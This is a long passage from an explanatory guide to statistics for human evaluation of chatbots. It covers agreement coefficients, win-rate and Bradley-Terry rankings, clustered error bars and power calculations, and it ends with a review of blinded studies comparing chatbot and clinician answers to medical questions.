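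Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object to AC1's formula. When both raters have the same acceptance rate, 2 × p × (1 − p) is the probability that two independent raters will disagree, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. As verdicts become more lopsided, chance agreement becomes more likely, yet AC1 rises for a given percentage agreement. Two raters who each accept a random 90% of answers would agree on 82% of them, which gives a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.78. Even with the lowest agreement possible at that acceptance rate, AC1 would be 0.76.

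For chatbot studies, the objection is more convincing when the study aims to find rare bad answers. If the question is only how often two raters give the same verdict, AC1 and prevalence-adjusted kappa are reasonable additions, but the plain percentage is easier to understand. Researchers can avoid most of the argument by publishing the four counts, and can get a more useful kappa by including more bad answers in the test.

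High agreement by chance is common because most chatbot answers are acceptable. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), diabetes specialists rated answers by an AI system and by clinicians to questions about glucose monitoring. About 90% of the safety ratings were "no concern". Two raters who gave that rating at the same rate, but chose the answers at random, would have agreed about 82% of the time.

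Votes between two chatbots raise the same problem when one chatbot is much better. Suppose two raters each prefer chatbot A on 95 of 100 questions, and their five exceptions never coincide. The counts match the first set in the table, so kappa is −0.05, even though both raters think A is better. If a researcher instead labelled the two answers to each question "first" and "second" at random before calculating kappa, each rater would have chosen "first" about half the time, and kappa would be about 0.80. The first calculation tests whether the raters agree on the exceptions, and the second tests whether they choose the same answer more often than they would by picking at random. Researchers who report kappa for votes should therefore explain how they coded the votes.

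### Weighted kappa for ordered scales

Ordinary kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as no closer than a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa makes larger gaps count for more:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed average penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty for a disagreement is the number of steps between the two scores. With quadratic weights, it is that number squared, so a gap of three steps counts nine times as much as a gap of one.

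*The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) uses diagnoses by two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, who reviewed the records of 149 Winnipeg patients. Each rated multiple sclerosis as certain, probable, possible or unlikely for every patient. They chose the same category for 64 patients (43%), and ordinary kappa is 0.21. But most of their disagreements were between neighbouring categories. Across all patients, their ratings were 0.74 steps apart on average, compared with 1.19 expected by chance, which gives a linear weighted kappa of 0.38. Squaring the distances between ratings gives a weighted kappa of 0.52.

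Which of these three values to use depends on how serious a big disagreement is, and researchers should decide this before they see the data. Votes with ties also form an ordered scale ("A is better", "tie", "B is better"), so weighted kappa can count a tie paired with a win as a smaller disagreement than two opposite votes.

### Krippendorff's alpha for many raters and missing ratings

Cohen's kappa works for two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more, but it ignores the order of categories and needs the same number of ratings for every answer. Krippendorff's alpha has neither restriction. It compares disagreement about the same answer with disagreement between scores picked from anywhere in the data:

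alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For votes or other unordered categories, disagreement is 0 if two verdicts match and 1 if they differ. For numerical scores, it is usually the squared difference between the two scores, and ordered categories have their own version. Suppose the three mechanics score four answers for clarity but skip some.

| Answer | Amina | Bruno | Carla | Average squared gap |
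|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | – | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 4 | – | 3 | – | none |

The calculation excludes answer 4 because it has only one score, leaving seven scores. The observed disagreement is the average of the last column, weighted by each answer's number of scores, which gives (2 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 3 × 0.67) / 7 = 0.57. The expected disagreement is the average squared gap between any two of the seven scores, which is 3.14. Alpha is 1 − 0.57 / 3.14, or 0.82.

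Xie, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *CLARA*, chose alpha for this reason. Their experts scored transcripts of group discussions from 0 to 100 on seven qualities, and only two or three experts scored each discussion.

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores, including totals and averages. It starts by dividing the variation in scores into parts. Some of it comes from real differences between answers, some from raters who are stricter or more generous overall, and the remainder from raters' reactions to particular answers and from random error. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022), in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, give these formulas, in which each term is a variance (the square of a standard deviation):

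ICC for one rater = answers / (answers + raters + remainder)

ICC for the average of k raters = answers / (answers + (raters + remainder) / k)

The average of several raters' scores is more reliable than a single rater's scores, unless the raters agree perfectly or not at all, because averaging cancels out part of the error. Researchers should report single-rater reliability if one person will do the rating in practice, and the reliability of the average if they will use an average.

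Both formulas measure absolute agreement. A version that measures consistency leaves out the "raters" term. If Amina scores three answers 2, 3 and 4, and Bruno scores them 3, 4 and 5, consistency is a perfect 1, but absolute agreement is 0.67. Bruno's higher scores don't matter when both raters score every answer and the aim is to rank the answers, but they do matter if a score below 3 means that an answer is unsafe to publish, or if the two raters score different answers. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise calculating both versions, because a higher consistency figure shows that some raters are systematically stricter.

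Published studies also describe their raters as "random" or "fixed". Random raters stand for a larger group, such as all diabetes specialists, while fixed raters are the only people whose ratings are of interest. Ten Hove and colleagues argue that "fixed" is rarely, if ever, the right choice, even for raters recruited for convenience, because a repeat of the study would probably use other people.

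The next table shows which measures suit which data. It is partly based on *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025), which suggests reporting two or more measures and checking that they lead to the same conclusion.

| Judgement | Two raters | Three or more raters | Some ratings missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote without ties, or a yes-or-no verdict | Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa | Fleiss' kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
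| Vote with ties, or a score from 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa | Krippendorff's alpha or ICC | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Total or average score | ICC | ICC | Krippendorff's alpha, or an ICC designed for incomplete data |

An ordinary correlation coefficient is a poor substitute for any of these. Amina's and Bruno's scores correlate perfectly, even though the two raters never gave an answer the same score.

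### How many raters are enough

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliable an average will be from the reliability of one rater:

ICC for k raters = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

In the diabetes study, the ICC for one rater's overall quality score was 0.272. With three raters the formula gives 0.816 / 1.544, or about 0.53, and Guo and colleagues report 0.529. Turning the formula round gives the number of raters needed to reach a target:

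raters needed = target × (1 − ICC) / (ICC × (1 − target))

For a target of 0.8, this is 0.8 × 0.728 / (0.272 × 0.2), or 10.7, so the study would need about 11 raters per answer. It would need about 42 for clinical accuracy, where the ICC for one rater was 0.087, and 9 for empathy and for the usefulness of the suggested next steps, which both had an ICC of 0.324. Surprisingly, specialists agreed less about accuracy than about empathy, so an overall reliability figure can't replace a separate figure for each quality.

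These numbers are rough, because the confidence interval for clinical accuracy ran from 0.007 to 0.159, which corresponds to anywhere from 22 to more than 560 raters. The formula also assumes that additional raters would resemble the existing ones and make independent errors.

### The same raters can have different ICCs

An ICC depends on how much the answers differ, as well as on the raters. Guo and colleagues found an ICC of 0.154 among the AI's answers and 0.045 among the clinicians' answers, but 0.272 when they pooled the two. The pooled ICC was higher because the AI's answers scored an average of 0.78 points higher than the clinicians' on a five-point scale, so the pool contained larger differences.

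Half the answers came from each source, and the average ratings for the two sources were about 0.39 points above and below the overall average. This difference adds 0.39², or about 0.15, to the variance between answers. Within each source, the variance between answers was only about 0.04. The total variance of the ratings was about 0.72, and (0.15 + 0.04) / 0.72 is close to the reported pooled ICC of 0.272. The gap between the two sources therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the variance between answers in the pooled ICC. This calculation treats the published standard deviations as those of single ratings. Guo and colleagues describe them as those of three-rater averages, but on that reading the published ICCs are inconsistent with each other.

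The specialists broadly agreed that the AI's answers were better than the clinicians', but hardly agreed on which of the AI's answers were best. Ranking the AI's answers reliably would take about 22 raters, not 11. Agreement was higher for the AI's answers (0.154) than for the clinicians' (0.045), but the difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the specialists agreed more about the AI's answers.

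The scores for group discussions show the same effect. The experts' scores differed by an average of 7.9 points for a discussion's emotional climate and 10.9 points for how the group handled conflict. Alpha was still much higher for conflict (0.731 against 0.300), because the discussions differed much more in conflict than in climate. Xie and colleagues report an alpha of 0.637 across all seven qualities, but six of the seven had a lower alpha on their own, including one of −0.085. The pooled alpha is higher than those six because it also reflects differences between qualities, such as an average score of 47 for conflict and 77 for compatibility.

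This makes it risky to compare reliability across studies. For example, the ICC in the joint-infection study may be very low partly because its three chatbots scored about equally well.

### Why low agreement can coexist with a clear difference

Suppose every rater has a 60% chance of voting for chatbot A over chatbot B on every question. Two raters will agree on only 52% of questions (0.6² + 0.4²), and kappa will be 0 because neither rater's vote helps predict the other's. But after 1,000 independent votes, A will have about 600 and B about 400, a gap that would almost never occur by chance if the chatbots were equally good.

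Kappa and the ICC measure how well raters distinguish individual answers. Comparing the average scores of different sources requires much less agreement between raters, because random errors in hundreds of ratings largely cancel out. Guo and colleagues had 432 ratings for each source, so the average difference of 0.78 points had a narrow confidence interval (0.69 to 0.87), even though three raters' scores for any one answer were unreliable.

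Errors that raters share do not cancel out. The 864 ratings came from only six specialists, and if all six liked some irrelevant feature of the AI's style, the interval around 0.78 would be just as narrow. That shared bias would also raise the pooled ICC. The level of agreement is therefore not enough on its own to decide whether to trust or dismiss a clear average difference.

### What "fair" and "excellent" mean

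Many studies describe their coefficients in words. The most familiar labels come from Landis and Koch, who called a kappa below 0 poor, up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They introduced these divisions to discuss the two neurologists, and described them as "clearly arbitrary". The neurologists' agreement illustrates this, because it is fair with ordinary kappa and moderate with quadratic weights.

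Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, offer a stricter scale for the ICC. Below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. Another scale appears in *Treatment and Management of Anaplastic Thyroid Carcinoma*, an appraisal of cancer guidelines, where anything above 0.74 is excellent. The same number can get three different descriptions:

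| Value | Landis and Koch (for kappa) | Koo and Li (for ICC) | Thyroid cancer appraisal (for ICC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| 0.45 | Moderate | Poor | Fair |
| 0.70 | Substantial | Moderate | Good |
| 0.85 | Almost perfect | Good | Excellent |

Authors often mix the scales up. Guo and colleagues call their ICC of 0.272 fair, which fits Landis and Koch's scale for kappa, but it is poor on Koo and Li's scale for ICCs. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* wrongly credits Koo and Li with a scale on which 0.75 is already excellent. Vach and Gerke report that *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a 2013 study Gwet co-wrote, applied Landis and Koch's labels to AC1, and that many later studies did the same. Vach and Gerke consider this misleading because AC1 is nearly always higher than kappa, often by a lot.

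Koo and Li intend their scale for studies with at least 30 varied items and three raters, and want readers to apply it to the whole confidence interval. Many authors leave out these conditions. In *Comparative evaluation of large language models for esophageal cancer patient education* (2026), Hang, Yuan and colleagues had two blinded raters score 90 chatbot answers and described ICCs of 0.833 to 0.858 as excellent. These estimates are good on Koo and Li's scale. For understandability, the interval ran from 0.609 to 0.918, so the reliability could be anything from moderate to excellent.

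The choice of formula can change the label too. The speech corpus had an ICC of 0.751 for one rater and 0.99 for the average of its many raters. Ten Hove and colleagues warn that agreement in one dataset can range from poor to almost perfect depending on the coefficient, which allows researchers to search for the most flattering coefficient. A coefficient reported with its exact form and confidence interval is more informative than any label.

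### Disagreement as noise or information

All these formulas treat disagreement as error, but raters may also disagree because they hold different, defensible opinions. This probably explains some of the disagreement in the diabetes study. Guo and colleagues note that judgements of safety depend on local prescribing rules and the clinician's caution, as well as on facts. Of the 23 written comments explaining a safety warning, 15 were about whether a patient met the British health service's body-weight criteria for a GLP-1 drug, which is used for diabetes and weight loss. A specialist used to another country's rules might reasonably have accepted the same answers. If one specialist sees no concern and another sees a major one, an average of "minor concern" describes neither view.

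Much disagreement comes from raters' mistakes or from different readings of the scale. Carla, the mechanic, apparently missed the bad advice about the sprockets and would probably change her vote if someone pointed it out, so recording that vote as a valid minority opinion would preserve a mistake. Geijer and colleagues add that raters may see the same quality in an item but understand the steps of the scale differently, so that one person's 4 means the same as another's 5.

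Ten Hove and colleagues point out that a rater's particular reaction to an answer cannot be told apart from random error unless the rater scores that answer more than once. If Bruno prefers short answers today and again next month, his disagreement with Carla is stable, but if his votes change, much of it is random error. In the orthognathic study, the orthodontist's two rounds of accuracy scores agreed with each other no better than the orthodontist's scores agreed with the second researcher's. This small repeat test therefore gives little reason to think that the two raters held different opinions about accuracy.

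A rater can give the same judgement every time and still have a bad reason for it, such as a factual error. Disagreement about a fact, such as whether a new chain will slip on worn sprockets, is a reason to find out who is right. If raters disagree because their preferences differ, there may be nothing to correct, and researchers can report how many raters held each view.

Some researchers judge a model against the spread of human opinion. Xie and colleagues added a language model's scores to their experts' scores and found that overall alpha hardly changed (0.637 to 0.639), so the model disagreed with the experts about as much as they disagreed with one another. This test is demanding for conflict, where the experts largely agreed, but weak for compatibility, where their alpha was below zero and almost any moderate score would have fallen within the human range.

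## How paired judgements are turned into a result

Raters who often disagree can still produce a clear result if a study collects enough votes. Suppose raters compare chatbots A and B 200 times, and A wins 90 comparisons, loses 60 and ties 50. A's win rate, the share of all comparisons it wins, is 45%. Its win difference is the percentage it wins minus the percentage it loses:

win difference = (wins − losses) / all comparisons

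In this example, the difference between A's win and loss rates is (90 − 60) / 200, or 15 percentage points. The difference can range from −100 (A always loses) to 100 (A always wins), and it is 0 when A wins and loses equally often.

Ties are the main complication. The same 200 votes can produce any of these figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 90 / 200 | 45% |
| Win rate without ties | 90 / 150 | 60% |
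| Win rate with each tie as half a win | (90 + 25) / 200 | 57.5% |
| Win difference | (90 − 60) / 200 | 15 points |
| Win ratio | 90 / 60 | 1.5 |
| Win odds | (90 + 25) / (60 + 25) | 1.35 |

Measures that drop ties can make a small advantage look large. If A had won 9 comparisons, lost 6 and tied 185, its win ratio would still be 1.5, but its win difference would be only 1.5 percentage points. *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* gives an example from medicine, where researchers compare pairs of patients in the same way. In one heart trial, 38% of the pairs were ties. The win ratio was 1.48, but the win odds, which count ties, were 1.28. The win ratio correctly describes the pairs that had a winner, but readers may think it describes all pairs.

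When a study compares more than two chatbots, researchers can average each chatbot's win difference across its opponents. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this for four systems in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. One system appeared more often than the others, so they reweighted the votes to make every pair count equally. The average depends on which opponents are included, so adding a weak chatbot would raise the other chatbots' averages.

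### The Bradley-Terry and Davidson models

The Bradley-Terry model turns votes on many pairs into one ranking. It gives each chatbot a positive number, its strength, and predicts the winner from the two strengths:

probability that A beats B = a / (a + b)

If A's strength is 3 and B's is 2, A should win 3/(3 + 2), or 60%, of the time. A computer finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Only their ratios matter, since doubling every strength leaves the predictions unchanged. Elo ratings use the same formula on a different scale, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the strength.

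The model can also predict the result for a pair that nobody has compared. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 2, and B beats C at the same odds, A should beat C at 9 to 4, or 69% of the time.

Bradley-Terry has no place for ties. Some researchers count each tie as half a win and half a loss. In 1970 the statistician Roger Davidson instead extended the model with a number v for how common ties are:

probability that A wins = a / (a + b + v√(ab))

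probability of a tie = v√(ab) / (a + b + v√(ab))

Strengths of 1.5 and 1, with v at 0.68, reproduce the 45% wins, 30% losses and 25% ties in the example.

Davidson's model predicts the most ties between equally strong chatbots. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) questions whether ties indicate equal strength. In three sets of public votes, 30 to 40% of comparisons were ties. Ties were 37% more likely on the questions a language model rated easiest, but hardly depended on how close the two chatbots' ratings were. Davidson's model would also lead us to expect a weak link with closeness. If equal chatbots tie 35% of the time, it still predicts 34% when one is twice as strong as the other. The effect of easy questions is a bigger problem for the model, which does not take the question into account.

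A single v may also be inadequate if chatbots differ in their tendency to tie. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found errors of more than 10% when they fitted ties in public votes with a single v. Letting the tendency to tie vary between chatbots cut the errors roughly a hundredfold.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Both models assume that one scale of quality explains every comparison. They also assume that preferences are consistent. If A wins at least half its comparisons with B, and B wins at least half its comparisons with C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

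Real votes can break this rule even if every rater is perfectly consistent. Suppose Amina, Bruno and Carla, the mechanics from the invented example, rank three answers as follows:

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | A | B | C |
| Bruno | B | C | A |
| Carla | C | A | B |

Suppose answer A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. Bradley-Terry would give all three answers the same strength and predict an even split for each pair instead of two to one. Such a cycle can arise when raters value different things. *ELSPR* (2025), which studies cycles in language models used as judges, gives the example of answers that differ in rigour, vividness and richness. It notes that cycles can also arise when the differences between answers are too small for a judge to notice.

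Cycles are possible even if all raters agree on the quality of every answer. Demler and Győrffy‐Kerekes (2026), in *Long Run Non‐Transitivity of Win Ratio and How to Rule It Out*, give a numerical example that they apply to medical treatments. In terms of chatbots, it looks like this:

| Chatbot | Quality of its answers | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 on 40% of questions, 2 on the rest | 3.2 |
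| B | 4 on 70% of questions, 1 on the rest | 3.1 |
| C | 3 on every question | 3.0 |

Suppose that whether A answers a question well is unrelated to whether B does. A then beats B on 58% of questions, made up of the 40% where A scores 5 and the 18% where A scores 2 and B scores 1. B beats C on 70% and C beats A on 60%, which completes a cycle that more votes would only confirm.

Which chatbot comes first now depends on the method. A has the highest average quality, but B has the highest average win rate (56%, against 49% for A and 45% for C). A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons would therefore rank B first, even though A usually beats B. Researchers can reveal such conflicts by publishing the win rate for every pair alongside the ranking. Feng and colleagues did this and treated their Davidson ranking as exploratory because of the model's assumptions.

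### Error bars when votes are not independent

A win difference of 15 points from 200 votes is an estimate, and its uncertainty can be calculated from the individual votes. Counting each win as 1, each tie as 0 and each loss as −1 gives a variance of 0.75 − 0.15², or about 0.73, where 0.75 is the share of votes that were not ties. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary between repeated studies, is √(0.73 / 200), or about 6 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 3 to 27 points.

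This assumes 200 independent votes. Suppose instead that the study had 50 questions with four raters each. If B makes an obvious mistake on one question, all four raters will probably vote for A, so the fourth vote adds little information. When votes on the same question have a correlation of r, the variance of the win difference grows by this factor:

1 + (raters per question − 1) × r

With a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 3 × 0.3, or 1.9. The 200 votes then give about as much information as 105 independent ones. The standard error rises to 8.3 points and the interval widens to about −1 to 31. Because the interval now includes zero, the chatbots could be equally good.

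The same problem affects automatic tests. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error for a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages was three times as large after allowing for the shared passages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. In the example here, ignoring clustering made the standard error about 27% too small.

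Votes from the same rater are also clustered. If the same four people judged all 50 questions, a rater who likes A's style would favour it repeatedly. Because each rater contributes 50 votes, even a correlation of 0.05 between one rater's votes on different questions would add 49 × 0.05 to the factor, bringing it to 4.35 and widening the interval to about −10 to 40.

### Resampling whole questions or whole raters

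The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by simulating repeats of the study. A computer draws 50 questions at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and keeps all four votes on each question drawn. It calculates the win difference, then repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives the 95% confidence interval. Drawing individual votes instead would break up the clusters of votes on the same question and again make the interval too narrow.

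Resampling questions shows how much the result might change with other questions and the same kind of raters, while resampling whole raters, with all their votes, shows how much it might change with other raters. Feng and colleagues resampled questions for their main intervals, then repeated the calculation by resampling raters. Resampling raters requires a fair number of them, because four raters can be drawn in only 35 different combinations, which is too few to represent a wider profession.

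Researchers who want to generalise to both new questions and new raters can resample both. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested this on 350 conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. They simulated comparisons between two models, one slightly worse, and calculated p-values (the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference). With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for one measure was 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each conversation, and 0.045 when they kept track of who had rated what. In a set of social media comments, where the same people rated each batch of 20, accounting for these batches raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 for several measures.

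### Mixed-effects and ordinal models

A mixed-effects model estimates the sources of variation directly. For votes, a simple version is:

vote = A's average advantage + rater's leaning + question's leaning + remainder

The rater term allows for Bruno favouring A on every question, and the question term allows for all raters favouring A on a question that suits it. The model treats these tendencies as random draws from a wider population of raters and questions. It works well when votes are missing and can include other factors. Guo and colleagues, for example, used mixed-effects models to analyse their diabetes specialists' scores and included word count to see whether length was associated with quality.

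When raters score each answer, the statistical model also needs a term for how far each rater favours a particular chatbot. A term for the rater's general strictness is not enough alone, because strictness largely cancels out of the comparison. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar point about groups of related questions: a term for the group alone contributes little to the difference between language models, and researchers also need a term for each question within the group.

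Averaging scores from 1 to 5 can also mislead, because the steps between scores may not be equal. Suppose a 3 means that an answer contains a dangerous error, a 4 that it is sound, and a 5 that it is also elegant. A chatbot that gets 60% fives and 40% threes averages 4.2, higher than one that always gets a 4, although most patients would be better off with the second. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) shows that averaging can reverse the true preference between two systems in this way.

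An ordinal model uses only the order of the scores. It assumes that each answer has an underlying quality and that raters move from one score to the next, such as from a 3 to a 4, at cut-off points, which it estimates from the data. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) combined this approach with mixed effects to compare summarising systems. An ordinal model does not measure how harmful a 3 is, so researchers should also report the share of low scores. It can also be useful for paired judgements, since many studies let raters choose between "much better" and "somewhat better", and counting both as a win discards that distinction.

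### Permutation tests

A permutation test checks whether chance alone could produce the observed win difference. If A and B were equally good, swapping their names would not matter. A computer therefore flips the winner of each decided comparison with a probability of 50%, leaves ties unchanged, and recalculates the win difference. It repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of rounds with a win difference at least as far from zero as the observed one. Feng and colleagues used this test for their main results.

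For 90 wins and 60 losses, flipping each vote separately gives a p-value of about 0.02, but this treats the votes as independent. When the four votes on each question are correlated, the computer should flip all four together or not at all. For the 50 questions in the example, this raises the p-value to roughly 0.09. The usual threshold is 0.05, so the two versions would lead many researchers to opposite conclusions.

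### How many questions and how many raters

Before collecting votes, researchers should decide how small a difference they want to be able to detect. Miller gives a formula for automatic tests, and a version for votes is:

questions needed = 7.85 × variance × (r + (1 − r) / raters per question) / difference²

The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. With a variance of 0.73, a correlation of 0.3 and a true win difference of 15 points (0.15), the study needs:

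| Raters per question | Questions | Total votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 254 |
| 2 | 165 | 330 |
| 4 | 121 | 484 |
| 10 | 94 | 940 |

If every vote costs the same, adding new questions is better than adding votes on existing ones. At least 77 questions are needed however many raters vote on each, because extra votes on the same questions give no information about how the chatbots do on others. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions.

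The table assumes that different people judge different questions, or at least that individual raters have no strong leaning. If a few raters do all the judging, recruiting more people may help more than adding questions. More raters per question also make sense when suitable questions are scarce, or when researchers want a result for each question and not just the average. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that as many as 100 responses per item could be worthwhile. They were testing how closely models matched the spread of human responses, which is hard to estimate from three or four people.

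Many studies have been too small. According to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), the most common design at one language-technology conference, with three workers and 100 items, could reliably detect only large effects, about a fifth of the rating scale or more.

When raters score answers individually, giving both chatbots the same questions reduces the number of questions needed. If the chatbots' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, analysing the difference on each question halves the variance of the estimated gap between them. Miller's worked example understates this saving because it puts the variance at 1/9, when its own assumptions give 1/12. With the corrected figure, detecting a 3-point gap would take about 727 questions, not 969.

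### Why to fix the analysis in advance

Each additional quality scale increases the chance of a false positive. Feng and colleagues compared four systems on five scales, which made 20 main tests. Even if the systems were all equally good, we would expect about one of the 20 tests to give a p-value below 0.05. The tests are also not independent, because the same physicians rated answers on all five scales and the four systems' win differences on each scale must add up to zero.

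One way to limit false positives across many tests is Holm's method. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies it to every comparison, not just those a researcher might choose to report. With 20 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 / 20, or 0.0025, the next below 0.05 / 19, and so on until one fails. Another way is to name a single main outcome in advance and treat the others as supporting evidence.

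Splitting the results by subgroup adds more tests. Feng and colleagues reported 180 win differences once they had also split the results by answer length, type of rater and other factors, but they had specified which 20 were the main ones. Each subgroup also has fewer votes, so its interval is wider. If the 200 independent votes came equally from doctors and nurses, and A led by 15 points in both groups, each group's interval would run from about −2 to 32 points. Neither result would be statistically significant, although the combined one would be. Researchers who want to know whether two groups differ have to test the difference directly, because a significant result among doctors and a non-significant one among nurses does not show that the groups differ.

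A written plan should therefore define a win and specify how ties count, the main outcome, the subgroups, the method for handling clusters and which votes to exclude. Feng and colleagues excluded ratings that took under 10 seconds, and their statistician worked without knowing which system was which. Without such a plan, one analyst could drop the ties, treat the 200 votes as independent and report that A won a statistically significant 60% of comparisons, while another could use the same votes to report a 15-point win difference that might be zero.

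## Blinded expert studies of AI and professional answers

Many blinded comparisons of chatbots with professionals copy or respond to an early study of medical questions from Reddit. For *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) drew 195 questions at random from r/AskDocs, a forum where volunteers answer medical questions. Each question already had a reply from a physician whose credentials the moderators had checked. In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's launch, the researchers asked it the same questions, each in a new session.

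The researchers then deleted phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence", put each pair of answers in random order and labelled them 1 and 2. Three raters from a team of five health professionals read each question with both answers. They chose the better answer and scored both from 1 to 5 for quality of information and for empathy.

The raters preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of 585 judgements. Its answers averaged 4.13 for quality and 3.65 for empathy, compared with 3.26 and 2.15 for the physicians' answers. The confidence interval for the preference (75.0% to 81.8%) is about what 585 independent votes would give, but three raters judged every question, so their votes may be correlated. If votes on the same question had a correlation of 0.3, the interval would widen to about 74% to 83%, still a clear majority for ChatGPT.

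One questioner had hit their head on a metal bar while running. The physician listed symptoms, such as vomiting and confusion, for which the runner should go to an emergency room. ChatGPT gave a similar list with several paragraphs of explanation and reassurance. All three raters preferred ChatGPT's answer, although on average they scored the physician's slightly higher for quality (4.67 against 4.33). They probably preferred ChatGPT's answer for its empathy, which they scored 4.67 on average, against 2.33 for the physician's.

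### The criticisms and the studies that followed

ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52. Ayers and colleagues checked whether length explained the result by looking only at the longest quarter of the physicians' answers. Raters still preferred ChatGPT in 62.0% of those judgements. But that quarter included answers as short as about 62 words, while three-quarters of ChatGPT's answers had at least 168, so the check reduced the difference in length but still left a large one.

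Ayers and colleagues listed other weaknesses. The raters were also coauthors, which could have biased them even though they did not know who had written each answer. Nobody checked the answers separately for accuracy, and no patients rated them. The physicians were volunteers writing to people they had never met, so their replies may differ from what they would write to their own patients.

Later researchers changed one or more of these features. Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, took ten real exchanges from health records and asked ChatGPT to use about as many words as the human had. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* took its human answers from a German platform where specialists reply to questions in their own field, and studied them from the patient's perspective. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the Reddit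 comparison with a large sample of online participants, who also rated the chatbot's answers higher for quality and empathy. In an analysis of the wording, the physicians' answers appeared more hurried and validated the patient's feelings less.

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* made the biggest change to the human answers. It used 70 consecutive questions about drug treatment that hospital staff, nearly all physicians, had sent to an advice centre at Hannover Medical School. The centre's team had drafted each answer and a senior physician had approved it. The researchers estimate that an answer typically took 30 to 120 minutes. They compared these answers with ChatGPT's on the quality scale used by Ayers and colleagues.

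This time the three raters preferred the physicians' answers in 97.1%, 98.6% and 100% of cases. Both studies used GPT-3.5, and answer lengths were similar across the two, with medians in Hannover of 186 words for ChatGPT and 77 for the physicians. Raters therefore do not always prefer the longer answer. The careful human answers are one likely reason for the reversal, but the questions were also harder and in German, which made up little of the model's training data. The result is weak evidence about current models because GPT-3.5 is now several generations old.

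### The diabetes counselling study

Guo and colleagues used a newer model and asked specialists to write answers for the study. They built 12 cases from real recordings from continuous glucose monitors, which people with diabetes wear to track their blood sugar. Nine cases concerned type 1 diabetes and three concerned type 2. Each case paired a recording with an invented patient's treatment, diet, daily routine and worries. The questions ranged from why blood sugar rises after breakfast to whether a patient who struggles with their readings is failing.

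Six senior British diabetes specialists each answered 12 questions on each of two cases, for a total of 144 answers. The AI system, built on GPT-5.1, answered the same 144 questions. It received a summary of the glucose data, images of the traces, the patient's description and two passages retrieved from a collection of guidelines and educational material.

The same six specialists then became the raters. Each judged the answers to six cases, all written up by colleagues. Three specialists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, flagged any safety concerns and guessed whether a clinician or an AI had written it. The 288 answers received 864 sets of ratings. The raters saw the clinician and AI answers to a question together but scored each one instead of choosing a winner. Guo and colleagues do not describe randomising the order of the answers.

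The AI averaged 4.37 across the six qualities and the clinicians 3.58, an estimated difference of 0.78 points.

| Quality | AI | Clinicians | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 4.37 | 3.30 | 1.06 |
| Usefulness of next steps | 4.42 | 3.43 | 0.99 |
| Fit to the patient | 4.25 | 3.38 | 0.87 |
| Clarity | 4.44 | 3.73 | 0.71 |
| Clinical accuracy | 4.40 | 3.84 | 0.56 |
| Agreement with guidelines | 4.31 | 3.82 | 0.50 |

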